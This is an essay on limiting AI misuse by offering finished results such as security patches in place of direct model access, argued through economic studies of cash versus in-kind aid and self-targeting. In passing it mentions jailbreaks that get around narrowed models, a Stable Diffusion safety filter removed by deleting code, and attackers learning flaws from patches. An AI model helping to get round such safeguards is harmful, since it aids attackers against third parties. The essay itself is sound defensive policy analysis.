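# Supplying Finished Results Instead of General AI Capability to Limit Misuse

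## What it means to supply a result instead of a capability

An AI developer with a powerful model can help other people by letting them use the model, or by running the model itself and giving them what it produces. The choice matters most when the same skill can serve both honest and harmful ends, such as finding flaws in software. It resembles an older choice in economics and foreign aid between giving people money and giving them food, vouchers or funds tied to one purpose.

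A hospital worried about flaws in the software that holds its patient records could use an AI model in two ways. With direct access, users can instruct the model freely, within whatever safeguards apply, and see its raw output. Hospital staff could ask where the flaws are, how an intruder would get in, what code would do it, and how to fix the flaws. Nothing limits the questions to the hospital's own software, so a thief with an employee's password could ask about another hospital's. With a result-only service, the provider runs the model on a fixed task and users receive only the finished product. The hospital's staff would submit its code and get back patches, which are small changes that fix the flaws, but they would never instruct the model themselves.

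Services close to the second kind already exist. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) justifies them by arguing that direct access carries the most risk, because a malicious user can try to steer the model, and that the risk is "much lower" when users receive only a patch or a security alert. The company does not quantify the difference.

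### Misuse, dual-use and uplift

In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) define misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", which excludes accidents and incompetence. They concede that people disagree about what counts as harmful, and they keep to cases that large parts of society would recognise as harmful. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft guidelines, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), also distinguish deliberate harm from accidents.

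A capability is dual-use when it is useful for both legitimate and harmful ends. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a study of how to give defenders better AI than attackers, gives the example of a proof-of-concept exploit, a program that shows a flaw can be used to break in. It helps a defender decide which flaws to fix first, but an attacker can build it into malware. Both may ask for it in identical words. Because the difference lies in who is asking and why, a filter that looks only at the content of a request will refuse some honest users and let some harmful ones through, as *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) points out.

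General capability means skill, tools or model access that the holder can use for many purposes, including ones the provider did not intend. Models trained on broad data are an obvious example because people can apply them in fields their developers never considered. The U.S. AI Safety Institute therefore counts generality among the obstacles to anticipating misuse.

Uplift is a person's chance of completing a task with help minus their chance without it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) defines the baseline for harmful uplift as what a determined person could do with the documents, search engines and ordinary software they already have.

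*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that measured such a difference. For eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group had the internet, and the other had the internet plus the leading models of summer 2025, without the usual safety classifiers. In the model group 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% in the internet group, a difference of 1.4 percentage points that is well within chance. Only nine people completed it, so the trial could easily have missed a modest effect. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated a 1.4-fold improvement with the models, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

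The results are very different for work done at a computer. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study in which novices with a model were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet on biology tasks that need no laboratory. Models have also improved considerably since mid-2025. Uplift therefore depends on the combination of person, task and form of help, so a model's uplift can't be given as a single figure.

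The word "uplift" covers good effects as well as bad ones, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes. In the hospital example, one uplift is the increase in the hospital's chance of fixing its own software, and the other is the increase in somebody's chance of breaking into someone else's. A result-only service is meant to keep the first and bring the second close to zero.

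### From downloadable models to finished results

Several forms of help lie between handing over everything and handing over a patch. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) places ways of releasing a model on a spectrum from fully closed to fully open. A similar spectrum can include results and order the forms of help from the easiest to reuse for other purposes to the hardest.

Downloadable weights are at one end of the range. Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine its output. Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 are models with downloadable weights. Anyone with the file can run the model on their own machines, retrain it and pass it on. Built-in safeguards offer limited protection. Anderljung and Hazell report that users of early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion could disable its safety filter by deleting a few lines of code.

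A developer that offers direct access to a model on its own servers keeps the controls listed in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which are monitoring usage, limiting the rate of requests, cutting off users, updating the safeguards and withdrawing the model. Direct access with safeguards also blocks whole classes of request. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 broadly on these terms, with a block on dual-use cyber work.

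Access for vetted users does not quite fit this order, because it limits how many people have the capability but gives each of them more of it. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, for example, checks organisations and then loosens the safeguards for them, so a vetted security team can do more with the model than the public can.

The next option is a tool limited to one task. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes a chatbot built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, that answers only mathematics questions. The application inserts each question into a template of sample answers, including a refusal to name a presidential candidate, in the hope that the model will follow the same pattern. *Asymmetry by Design* proposes "cyber-tool provision", a version of a general model that is useful only for software and security work. A criminal who obtained it could not use it for biology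 but could still use it to attack computers. Some ways of narrowing a model, such as training it to refuse or filtering its output, are also vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around the safeguards.

In the strictest form of this approach, the recipient gets only a finished result. DeepMind did this early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when it gave biologists its AlphaFold 2 model's predictions of the virus's protein structures without building an interface to the model. In the most restrictive scheme in *Asymmetry by Design*, the owner of a very capable system carries out simulated attacks for defenders, and almost no one outside the owner's organization uses the system directly.

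### The comparison with cash and goods

Economists describe a comparable range in the forms that government aid can take. Gadenne and Singhal's *The Form of Transfers* (2024) distinguishes cash, which the recipient can spend on anything, from vouchers and in-kind transfers. A voucher can be spent only on listed goods or at listed sellers, up to a sum of money or a quantity. An in-kind transfer provides a particular good or service, and in their definition the government also increases the local supply of it. Earmarking means giving money on condition that the recipient spends it on a named purpose. The textbook preference is for cash, since the recipient can still use it to buy the good. Gadenne and Singhal stress that the boundaries blur, because a very restrictive voucher works much like an in-kind transfer and a loose one works almost like cash.

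| Form of AI help | What the recipient controls | Nearest form of transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | Every use, change and copy | Cash |
| Direct access | Every instruction, while the provider keeps the service open | Cash in instalments that the giver can stop |
| Direct access with safeguards | Every instruction outside the blocked classes | Cash with a list of forbidden purchases |
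| Access for vetted users | A wider set of instructions, for a purpose the provider has approved | Earmarked money |
| A tool limited to one task | The material that goes into the tool | Voucher |
| A finished result | The use of that result | Good in kind |

The pairing is an inference drawn from two separate literatures, one about food, fuel and household budgets and the other about AI models and attackers. Neither literature can be cited as authority for it.

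The comparison is loosest in the first row. A family that spends its transfer on rice has no transfer left, but information is not used up in this way. A model can answer its ten-thousandth question as well as its first, and copying its weights leaves the original intact. Theft from a food programme leaves sacks missing and cannot exceed what the programme bought, whereas weights can be copied any number of times with nothing missing. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) likens weights more to encryption than to centrifuges, which officials can trace and so control reasonably well through export rules. It also warns against simply closing access, which may push users towards sources that nobody oversees.

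The restriction also has a different motive. A government that hands out food usually wants the family to eat better, and if a few families sell theirs, the programme has still mostly worked. An AI provider restricts its help largely to protect outsiders, and one recipient in a thousand could account for nearly all the harm. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* makes a related distinction: research on ordinary AI assistance looks at average gains for typical users, while research on misuse has to look at the worst case for a determined user. An economist's finding about the average household may therefore not apply to attackers.

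### Software as information and software as a tool

Shevlane's chapter argues that a provider can let people use a model without giving them possession of it. When he wrote it, the debate about responsible release in AI was mostly about which models, code and methods to make public and which to hold back. Shevlane pointed out that a trained model is both a file that people can inspect, copy and share, and a tool that does work when run on the right computer. A developer can lend the tool and keep the file, much as a keycard gives access to certain rooms of a building. He called this structured access. It needs controls on who may use the system and for what, and controls on modification and reproduction so that nobody can rebuild the system without the controls on use.

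Selective disclosure, or publishing only the safe parts, works for facts because they can be separated, he argued. For example, a state can reveal how many warheads it has and keep their locations secret. It doesn't work for "how to" information, such as weapon blueprints and software code, because each piece has many applications, some good and some bad. No amount of disclosure allows only the good ones, since a user either knows too little to use the technology at all or knows enough to use it as they like.

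Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot whose output was often offensive. The researchers published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users couldn't generate anything unless they found a substitute for that code online, which gave them full use of the model. Shevlane allows that the more persistent users may have been more responsible on average, but this is a very crude method of control. OpenAI's decision to release the smaller versions of its GPT-2 model first had a similar defect, since they were worse at everything, including harmless uses.

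Later work weakens the claim somewhat. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a way to train a model so that its knowledge of a subject such as virology or nuclear physics sits in a part the developer can leave out. The largest model in those experiments had 5 billion parameters, while the U.S. definition of a dual-use foundation model starts at tens of billions. If the method works at that size, developers could publish models that lack knowledge of a dangerous subject. That would help where harmful and beneficial uses depend on different subjects. It would help much less in software security, where defenders and attackers use the same skill to find flaws, so Shevlane's argument seems to me to hold there.

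He adds two reasons against relying on disclosure. First, a developer cannot take back information it has disclosed, which matters because developers are poor at forecasting what a technology will do, and its effects may change as other technologies arrive. Second, recipients can pass the information on, so a developer that shares a model with a chosen few cannot guarantee that they will keep it to themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* confirms the first point for model weights. Hosting sites can take a model down, which hinders casual users, but copies stored or posted elsewhere remain. Shevlane, in *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, connects this irreversibility to the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that by the time a technology's effects are plain, they are already irreversible. A developer that still holds the model can narrow or withdraw access.

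A result-only service is more restrictive than controlled access to a model, because the user gets neither the model file nor use of the model. But the result is usually information too, so the argument about "how to" information also applies to it. Withholding the model does little good if the result is a set of instructions that can be used generally. A working exploit is a set of instructions for breaking in, no matter who ran the model that wrote it. A patch is much narrower, though a skilled reader may learn something from it about the flaw it fixes.

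The standard objection to structured access is that it centralises power in developers, who may have commercial reasons for their decisions and answer to no one for them. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules. He also doubts that open release spreads power in the sense that matters, because it lets each user use the technology but gives them no say in how others use it. This is a fair reply about open release, but it is less reassuring about result-only services, where the provider decides which tasks are available.

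### What decides whether the restriction is worthwhile

Supplying only results may prevent very little misuse if the restriction is not binding. A restriction is binding if it makes the recipient choose differently than they would with unrestricted help of equal value. Much also depends on fungibility, the degree to which restricted help frees the recipient's own resources for other uses. For example, a criminal group that gets its own servers patched for free can put its programmers to work on break-ins. Another factor is substitution, getting an equivalent capability from another source when one source is restricted. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites estimates that downloadable models are only six months to a year behind the best closed ones.

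An honest user that receives only a finished result, such as a hospital, cannot ask a follow-up question or use the model on a problem that the provider did not foresee. Some of this loss may be worth accepting for self-targeting, which means designing help so that the intended recipients want it and others do not bother to claim it. A patch for the hospital's own records system, for example, is very useful to the hospital and almost useless to a burglar.

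The limits can fail if users prompt a narrow tool to do something else, or use a patch to work out the flaw it fixes. They can also fail through diversion, in which restricted help reaches people or uses that the giver did not intend, through resale, theft or sharing.

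## When a restriction changes what the recipient does

Economists studying food aid developed a test for whether a restriction binds. It starts from the textbook argument that a family is at least as well off with 100 in money as with food worth 100, because it can use the money to buy the same food. Since the family may end up with the same things either way, economists say that it weakly prefers cash.

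This reasoning assumes that the family can't resell the food. Currie and Gahvari (2008), in *Transfers in Cash and In-Kind*, a survey of the theory and evidence, note that goods are effectively the same as cash once people can sell them. It also matters whether recipients can add to what they are given. A family with food vouchers can spend its own money on more food, but a family offered a free flat of a fixed size usually has to take that flat or nothing. In that case, every family would prefer the cash except one that would have chosen a flat of exactly that size anyway.

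### When a voucher binds

The economist Herman Southworth published the standard analysis of food subsidies in 1945. In his analysis, a food voucher changes what a household buys only if the voucher is worth more than the household would have spent on food if given the same amount in cash.

Suppose a household has 500 and spends 20% of whatever it has on food. Without help, it spends 100 on food and 400 on other things. If it received 100 in cash, it would have 600 and spend 120 on food. A voucher for 100 of food leads to the same result even though it can only be spent on food, because the household uses the voucher for the first 100, adds 20 of its own money and has 480 left for everything else.

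A voucher for 200 does change what the household buys. With 700 in cash, the household would spend only 140 on food, but it can use the voucher only for food, so it spends 200. The restriction shifts 60 of spending from other goods to food.

| Help received | Food bought | Other goods bought |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 400 |
| 100 in cash | 120 | 480 |
| Voucher for 100 | 120 | 480 |
| 200 in cash | 140 | 560 |
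| Voucher for 200 | 200 | 500 |

The voucher starts to bind at 125, which is 20% of 625. A voucher for 110 is more than the household used to spend on food, but it doesn't bind, because the household would spend 122 on food if it had 610 in cash. Whether a restriction binds therefore depends on what the recipient would do with unrestricted help, not on what the recipient did before.

The same point holds without the 20% rule. A household with income *y* and a voucher worth *b* that spends *f* on food has *y* − max(0, *f* − *b*) left for other goods. With cash instead of the voucher, it would have *y* + *b* − *f*. The two amounts are equal whenever *f* is at least as large as *b*. Hastings and Shapiro (2018), in *How Are SNAP Benefits Spent?*, prove that a household that chooses to spend more on food than its voucher covers would have made the same choice with cash, given ordinary assumptions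 about preferences. Researchers can therefore judge whether a voucher should change what households buy by checking whether they add their own money to it.

The table also shows how much money a voucher frees. The voucher for 100 raises spending on other goods by 80, because the household stops paying for most of the food it used to buy itself. Doubling the voucher raises that figure only to 100, because the household then spends none of its own money on food. No voucher can free more than the recipient was already spending on what it covers, a limit that doesn't apply to cash.

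Recipients may value a voucher below its face value even when its restriction doesn't change what they buy. Until 1979, American households had to buy their food stamps, at about 35 cents for each dollar's worth. Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and Rafkin (2026), in *When Food Stamps Became Free*, estimate that enrolment rose by about a quarter when the charge ended. If the stamps had been as good as cash and no trouble to claim, the new enrollees would already have paid the 35 cents. The researchers estimate that recipients valued a dollar of stamps at 59 cents on average. They attribute much of the 41-cent gap to the hassle and stigma of enrolling, since most recipients would have bought more food than the stamps covered anyway.

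### What households and governments did

*Testing Paternalism* (Cunha, 2012) compares food aid with cash in Mexico. A government food programme randomly assigned 208 poor rural villages to receive a monthly basket of food, 150 pesos in cash, or nothing. The basket held ten items, including beans, rice, oil and powdered milk. It cost the government about 150 pesos wholesale but was worth about 205 pesos at village prices, so Cunha scaled up the effects of the cash to compare the two at equal value.

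For food as a whole, the results fit Southworth's theory. Almost every household given cash ate more than 205 pesos' worth of food a month, so the basket should not have made households eat more food overall than they would have with cash, and apparently it didn't. The increases in food consumption from the basket and from an equal sum in cash differed by about four pesos per person a month, which could easily be due to chance.

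The results for single foods were very different. Beans were a staple, and only about 10% of households given cash ate less of them than the basket supplied. About 90% consumed less powdered milk than the basket supplied, and most of these consumed none. The basket raised consumption of powdered milk by about 25 pesos per person, while an equal sum in cash raised it by 5. Families given the basket also cut their consumption of liquid milk by nearly 13 pesos per person, so part of the extra powder replaced other milk. The restriction did bind on powdered milk, but it had a smaller effect on dairy overall, and Cunha could detect no effect on total food.

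American households departed much further from the theory. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), formerly food stamps, puts money on a card that works only for groceries. Hastings and Shapiro studied the purchases of nearly half a million regular customers of one grocery chain between 2006 and 2012. They focused on 24,456 households that had gone at least six months without using SNAP and then used it for at least six months. These households received just over $200 a month on average, and their monthly spending on eligible food rose by about $110.

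Two other comparisons gave the same result. One used the fact that households often leave the programme at six-month intervals, when they must prove again that they qualify. The other used benefit increases that Congress passed in 2008 and 2009. In each case, food spending changed by 50 to 60 cents for every dollar of benefit.

Southworth's theory implies a much smaller number. Of the households that ever used SNAP, 94% spent more on eligible food in months without it than they received in months with it, so for them the benefit should have worked like cash. Hastings and Shapiro estimated the effect of cash from swings in petrol prices, which changed how much money the same households had left for everything else. Their food spending barely changed, and the estimates rule out an effect above about 10 cents per dollar, so $200 in cash would have added at most about $20 of food.

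Households that joined SNAP do not seem to have moved enough of their shopping to this chain to explain the result. They would have had to move about 15 percentage points of their food spending, and data on purchases across many shops suggest a shift of about one point. Hastings and Shapiro favour an explanation based on mental accounting, the habit of treating money differently according to where it came from. People they interviewed at a food pantry often gave different answers when asked how they would spend extra benefits and extra cash. New recipients also became less careful shoppers, using fewer coupons and buying fewer of the shop's own-brand products, but only for items that SNAP covers.

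Later data are mostly consistent with this. In *How Were Extra SNAP Benefits Spent?*, Hacıoğlu Hoke (2025) found that food spending rose by about half of the emergency increase in benefits during the COVID-19 pandemic, with little or no change in other spending. She used average benefits because she could not observe each household's. Her estimate is based on a $150 monthly rise in food spending, but the rise was $100 when compared with similar households outside the programme, which would lower the estimate to about a third.

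Even Hastings and Shapiro's estimate implies a good deal of fungibility. If $200 in benefits raises food spending by $110, the household is spending $90 less of its own money on food. The restriction had an effect that the theory did not predict, but nearly half of the benefit still freed money for other uses.

*Paternalistic Social Assistance* (Chorniy, Finkelstein and Notowidigdo, 2025) is the study most relevant to harmful use. It linked South Carolina benefit records from 1998 to 2019 with health records. Emergency visits for drug and alcohol use rose by 20 to 30% in the week after poor elderly or disabled adults received a monthly cash benefit. They did not change after people received SNAP food benefits, which arrive on different days for different people. The cash payments were about four times as large, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for this. Most SNAP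 recipients could have used the benefit to free up money for drink or drugs, but these data show no sign that they did.

Economists have studied whether earmarking foreign aid changes how the recipient government spends its money. *A Panel Data Analysis of the Fungibility of Foreign Aid* (Feyzioglu, Swaroop and Zhu, 1998) compared aid and public spending across developing countries. Governments that received loans earmarked for agriculture, education or energy cut their own spending in those sectors and used the money elsewhere, but they spent loans for transport and communication on the intended purpose.

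In *Fungibility and the Flypaper Effect of Project Aid*, van de Walle and Mu (2007) studied a World Bank project to repair rural roads in Vietnam. They found that some of the aid led to new roads instead of repairs, but the money was still spent on roads. Economists call this a flypaper effect because the money sticks where it lands. Total spending on roads would not have revealed the diversion from repairs to construction.

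### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how broadly a study defines the restricted good. Restricting Mexican households to a set basket changed how much powdered milk they consumed, but not how much food they consumed overall. The Vietnamese aid shifted from road repairs to new roads, but it was still spent on roads. *SNAP Eligible Products and Behavioral Demand* (2023) uses a model to estimate that if SNAP no longer covered soda, soda purchases would fall by 18% but sugar from drinks would fall by only 7%, because households would buy more juice. Judging the restriction's effect on sugar by soda purchases would make it look more than twice as large as it is.

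The effect of cash also differs from place to place. Families in the Mexican trial were very poor and already spent about 60% of their budgets on food. When they received cash, food made up 63% of the increase in their consumption. Cash therefore produced most of the increase in food consumption that the basket could, which left little difference to detect. American SNAP recipients spend about 18% of their budgets on food at home, and an extra dollar of cash hardly changes their grocery spending, so any effect of the restriction is much easier to see. Some Mexican families may also have thought of the cash as food money because, unlike the money Americans saved on petrol, it came from a food programme that also offered nutrition classes.

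Some of the apparent support for the theory comes from imprecise estimates. Hoynes and Schanzenbach (2009), in *Consumption Responses to In-Kind Transfers*, used the county-by-county introduction of food stamps between 1961 and 1975 and concluded that households treated stamps and cash alike. They estimated that households spent an extra 16 to 32 cents on food per dollar of stamps and 9 to 10 cents per dollar of cash, but the margins of error on the stamp estimates were 17 to 27 cents in either direction. These results are consistent with full fungibility and also with an effect several times that of cash.

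An average can also combine households whose spending the restriction changes with households whose spending it doesn't. In the early 1990s the U.S. government ran trials in which some recipients got cash instead of food stamps. Fraker, Martini and Ohls (1995) estimated that food spending fell by 18 to 28 cents for each dollar converted to cash. Hoynes and Schanzenbach report that Schanzenbach's later reanalysis found no difference among households that were already spending more on food than their stamps covered. The whole effect came from a substantial shift among the rest. This reading is disputed, because other researchers have analysed the same trials and rejected fungibility, but it is what Southworth's theory predicts.

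However, Hastings and Shapiro find a large effect among households for which the voucher should have been as good as cash. The best explanation available is mental accounting, which describes how people behave rather than what the restriction makes possible. A SNAP household could still move another $90 of its own money out of food, and one that kept careful accounts probably would.

### What the user could already do alone

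Again by inference, Southworth's test implies that a result-only service's restriction changes what a misuser does if they would have used direct access to attack someone and cannot do so without it.

A restriction therefore doesn't prevent anything the user could already do alone. An attacker who has a working exploit, or a downloadable model good enough to write one, can break into the hospital whether the provider offers direct access, patches or no service at all. The provider could refuse a thousand dangerous requests without preventing a single break-in. Similarly, restricting the novices in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues would have had little measurable effect on how many completed the core tasks, even if they had asked the model alarming questions.

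As with the household and its voucher of 110, the effect of a restriction is the difference between what attackers would do now with direct access and what they do now without it. This difference can shrink while the provider's rules stay the same, because attackers may acquire other tools. A provider that looks only at how little attackers managed before the model existed could therefore wrongly conclude that the restriction is holding them back.

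The soda example also suggests caution in measuring a restriction's effect. If a provider's model refuses to write exploits but explains in detail how a flaw works, some users will use the explanation to write their own. The model would then write no exploits, but break-ins would fall by less. Providers can easily count refusals, but that count doesn't measure how many break-ins they prevented.

Hoynes and Schanzenbach found that only 5% of food stamp recipients spent no more on food than their stamps covered, so the restriction hardly matters for a nutrition programme. A result-only service that constrained only 5% of would-be attackers could still be well worth having if they included the most dangerous ones. But they might be the least capable attackers, who lack alternatives because they lack skill, and knowing the share alone isn't enough to tell which group they are.

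The same test applies to honest users, except that here the provider hopes the restriction won't change what they do. A hospital that would have used direct access only to patch its software loses nothing if it receives the patches instead, but a hospital with further questions for the model loses the chance to ask them. A restriction places little burden on honest users if most of them still get what they would have chosen anyway, but to prevent misuse it must also take away what misusers would have chosen.

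### Freed time and money

The other lesson is about fungibility: help with harmless work can free up time for harmful work, as with the criminal group that gets its own servers patched for free. Suppose the group has 500 hours of skilled work a month and spends 100 maintaining its servers and 400 on break-ins. When a result-only service takes over the maintenance, the group moves those 100 hours to break-ins, an increase of a quarter. The provider has supplied only harmless patches, and its records would contain nothing suspicious.

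As in the voucher example, the gain has a ceiling. However good the service becomes, it can free at most the 100 hours the group was already spending on maintenance. A group that spent only 10 hours can gain at most 10. Direct access has no such ceiling, because the model could also do the break-in work itself.

Whether the freed hours lead to more break-ins depends on what the group lacked. Suppose each break-in takes 50 hours and needs one working exploit that the group has not used before. The number of break-ins is then the smaller of the hours divided by 50 and the number of exploits. The group has time for eight break-ins with 400 hours and ten with 500. If it has plenty of exploits, the free maintenance leads to two more break-ins. If it has only three exploits, it carries out three break-ins in either case, and the extra hours don't help unless its members can spend them learning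 to find more flaws.

A group can redirect saved money more easily than saved time. If it no longer has to pay a maintenance programmer, it could spend the wages on exploits, provided it can find a seller. The same service might therefore help an organised group with money and contacts a fair amount, while doing nothing for an isolated amateur. A provider usually can't predict the effect because it won't know what a group is short of.

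Such a group would probably move its resources more fully than households do. The American evidence suggests that households use about half of a food benefit for extra food, as the government intended. But mental accounting is a habit of people managing a household budget, and a group that plans its attacks has good reason to notice its idle programmers. The findings on drugs and alcohol also carry over poorly, because Chorniy and colleagues explain them partly by lapses of self-control soon after money arrives, and planned break-ins don't result from such lapses.

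Governments may be a better comparison because they allocate staff and money deliberately. Some moved earmarked aid to other sectors. In other cases, such as Vietnam, the aid stayed within the same kind of work, but that is not reassuring in software security, because the programmers who patch a server are the people in the group best qualified to break into one. If they spend their freed time within their own trade, it goes to the use that the provider most wants to avoid.

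A cautious provider could therefore assume that misusers will redirect all the time and money they save to misuse, and then ask whether time and money are what they lack. For most attackers and most results, the gain is probably small and of the same kind they get from cheap web hosting or accounting software. Direct access would save them the same time and also help with the break-ins, so this gain is not a reason to offer direct access instead.

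## How the form of help can sort honest users from misusers

The form of help can affect who asks for it, as well as what they do with it. Economists developed the idea of self-targeting for welfare programmes, where officials often can't tell people in need from people who only appear to be. AI providers have a similar problem telling honest users from attackers, although applying the idea to AI is again an inference.

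### The problem of impostors

In *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982) consider a government that wants to move money from a man who can earn a high wage to a woman who can earn only a low one. The government can see what people earn but not what they could earn. If it pays everyone whose income is below some limit, the man can work less, qualify for the payment and avoid the tax that funds it. Nichols and Zeckhauser call him an impostor, and the government has to keep the payment small to deter him.

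Their solution is to attach a condition that burdens the impostor more than the intended recipient. In their example, the woman would choose to earn 4.375, and if the government lets her, it can pay at most 1.25 without attracting the impostor. If it pays only people who earn 3.6 or less, it can raise the payment to 1.575. This cap burdens her only slightly, because with that payment she would have earned only about 4.2 anyway, but it burdens the impostor much more because he normally earns over 10. She ends up better off despite the cap because the payment is larger.

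The same reasoning applies to help in kind. Suppose a government pays $5,000 to people who report an income of $1,000. Genuine recipients then have $6,000 and spend $2,000 of it on cheap housing. Other claimants are impostors who hide another $9,000 of income and spend $4,000 on better homes. If the government replaces $2,000 of the cash with cheap housing, genuine recipients lose nothing, because they would have rented it anyway. Impostors get housing they don't want and value at less than $2,000, so only they lose from the change. Nichols and Zeckhauser would go further and offer housing worth $1,800 with $3,200 in cash. This would leave genuine recipients slightly worse off but make the offer even less attractive to impostors.

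Cheap housing is an example of what they call an indicator good, which intended recipients want more of than impostors do. They add that a government can sort people even with an "ordeal", a pure nuisance such as a tedious application. If a payment is worth 100 to one person and 10 to another, and the nuisance is as bad as losing 11 for each of them, the first still gains 89 by applying, while the second would lose 1 and stays away.

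Sorting works only if honest users value the restricted help more than misusers do. Let *H* be its value to an honest user, *M* its value to a misuser, and *c* the burden of claiming it, which for now is the same for both. Honest users claim the help if *H* is greater than *c*, and misusers stay away if *M* is less than *c*. The provider therefore needs to set *c* between *M* and *H*. Making the help worse sorts users only if it becomes much worse for misusers than for honest users.

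### An example with patches

Suppose direct access to a powerful model is worth 100 both to a company that wants to fix its own code and to an attacker. A patch for the company's code is worth 80 to the company and 5 to the attacker. Claiming either kind of help takes effort that offsets 10 of its value.

| Help offered | Value to owner | Owner's gain after effort | Value to attacker | Attacker's gain after effort |
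|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct access | 100 | 90 | 100 | 90 |
| Patch | 80 | 70 | 5 | −5 |
| Patch that also reveals something worth 20 to the attacker | 80 | 70 | 25 | 15 |

If the provider offers direct access, the owner and the attacker both sign up. More paperwork would not help, because any amount that deterred the attacker would also deter the owner. If the provider offers patches, the attacker stays away and the owner gains 70, which is 20 less than with direct access.

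The sorting depends on effort as well as the form of help. If patches took no effort to claim, the attacker would sign up to gain 5. If the effort is equivalent to a loss of anywhere between 5 and 80, the honest user still signs up and the attacker doesn't.

In the last row, the patch reveals something about the flaw it fixes, so the attacker returns. The provider could raise the required effort to 30, which would deter the attacker again but leave the owner with only 50. If the patch revealed something worth 75 or more to the attacker, he would value the patch at least as much as the owner does, and any effort that deterred him would also deter the owner.

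The calculation also changes if the attacker can spread the effort over many requests. If only registration takes effort, an attacker who registers once and then collects a hundred patches worth 5 each gets 500 for an effort of 10. The provider would need to require effort for each request, which would also burden honest owners of large amounts of code.

A hurdle works better if it is harder for an attacker to clear than for the owner. One example is asking for the complete source code, which the owner of private software already has but an attacker would have to steal. This hurdle is useless for open-source software, because anyone can download the code and submit it.

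The value of a patch to an attacker doesn't measure the harm he can do with it. An attacker who only wants to patch his own server may gain 5 without learning anything that helps him break into someone else's. Every impostor who gets into a welfare programme takes money meant for somebody else, but an attacker who gets into a result-only service may receive something harmless. Keeping him out therefore matters mainly when the result could still help in an attack.

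Nichols and Zeckhauser's point about generosity may be the more important one for AI. A provider that won't let strangers instruct its strongest model might still be willing to send them patches the model wrote. If the owner would otherwise get direct access to a weaker model, worth 50, then a patch worth 80 leaves the owner better off. The restriction makes the owner worse off only if the provider would otherwise have offered direct access to the strong model.

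### How well home care sorted people

Economists have tested this theory surprisingly little. In their review, Gadenne and Singhal mention two other possible ways to sort people, offering low-quality goods and making recipients queue, but they knew of no study that had documented either effect for help in kind. The most informative study of self-targeting through the form of help is about home care for elderly people.

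Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, pays professional carers to help people with tasks such as eating, dressing and bathing. In experiments that began in 1998, Arkansas, Florida and New Jersey randomly assigned people either to this service or to a budget they could spend on almost any kind of care. The budget was close to cash because they could use it to pay relatives, who in most cases were already providing a lot of care.

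Lieber and Lockwood (2018), in *Targeting with In-kind Transfers*, analysed the results for 2,470 participants aged 65 or over. People assigned to the service used an average of 14 hours of professional care a week, compared with 7 for those assigned to the budget. Many of the extra hours were apparently worth little to the people who received them. Lieber and Lockwood estimate that someone using 14 hours a week valued them at $54, which was 28% of the $192 they cost Medicaid.

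However, the service directed much more help to the people with the greatest demand for professional care. In Arkansas, participants assigned to it received care worth $133 a week on average, and the top 5% of users received $843. Among participants assigned to the budget, the heaviest users of professional care got about the same amount as everyone else, even though Medicaid had set the budgets using individual medical examinations. People's choices seem to have revealed differences in need that the examinations missed. Among participants whose allowed hours of care Lieber and Lockwood could see, 43% used fewer hours than their care plan allowed, possibly because people don't want a carer in their home for longer than necessary.

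Lieber and Lockwood weighed the better targeting against the wasted hours by modelling a person who does not yet know how much care she will need. In their model, the programme spends $7,150 a year per person, and providing all of it as care was worth $5,265 a year more to her than providing the same sum in cash. The best mixture paid 87% of the price of care and gave the rest of the money as cash, which was worth $6,416 a year more than cash alone. Once recipients knew their needs, they valued this mixture at only 49% of its cost on average. But a cash programme would have to cost 90% more to be equally valuable to someone who didn't know her needs yet.

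Most of this gain comes from insurance, so it depends on how much people dislike risk. When Lieber and Lockwood assumed that people dislike risk much less, the gain from the best mixture fell to $133. The dollar figures are therefore of little use for judging AI services, where sorting is meant to protect outsiders.

The finding that people's choices revealed more than examinations did is more relevant. Two security firms with the same credentials may want very different things from a model, and a provider might learn this from the service each chooses. But the light users in the home care experiments had no reason to disguise themselves. They used little care because they wanted little, whereas an attacker who wants something from a restricted service will look for a way to get it.

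The 28% figure also suggests that a restriction can sort people perfectly and still destroy most of the help's value to honest users. If the owner in the patch example valued a patch at 28 instead of 80, the attacker would still stay away, but the owner's gain would fall from 70 to 18.

### When hurdles put off the wrong people

Nichols and Zeckhauser accept that any workable set of restrictions will miss some impostors and turn away some intended recipients. Some behavioural economists object to hurdles more strongly, arguing that poverty leaves people with less attention to spare, so a complicated application may put off the neediest first.

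Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2019), in *Take-Up and Targeting*, tested this with about 30,000 people aged 60 or over in Pennsylvania who were probably eligible for SNAP food benefits but not receiving them. One group got a letter saying they probably qualified, with a number to call. Another got a similar letter and, if they called, help with the application over the phone. A third group got nothing. Nine months later, 6% of this third group had enrolled, compared with 11% of those sent only the letter and 18% of those also offered help.

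The people who enrolled because of the letters and phone calls were less needy than those who enrolled without them. SNAP pays less to people with higher incomes, and the average monthly benefit was $146 among enrollees who had no help, $115 in the letter group and $101 in the group offered assistance. The additional enrollees were also less sick. The usual hurdles had therefore disproportionately kept out better-off people, as Nichols and Zeckhauser's theory predicts and contrary to the behavioural objection.

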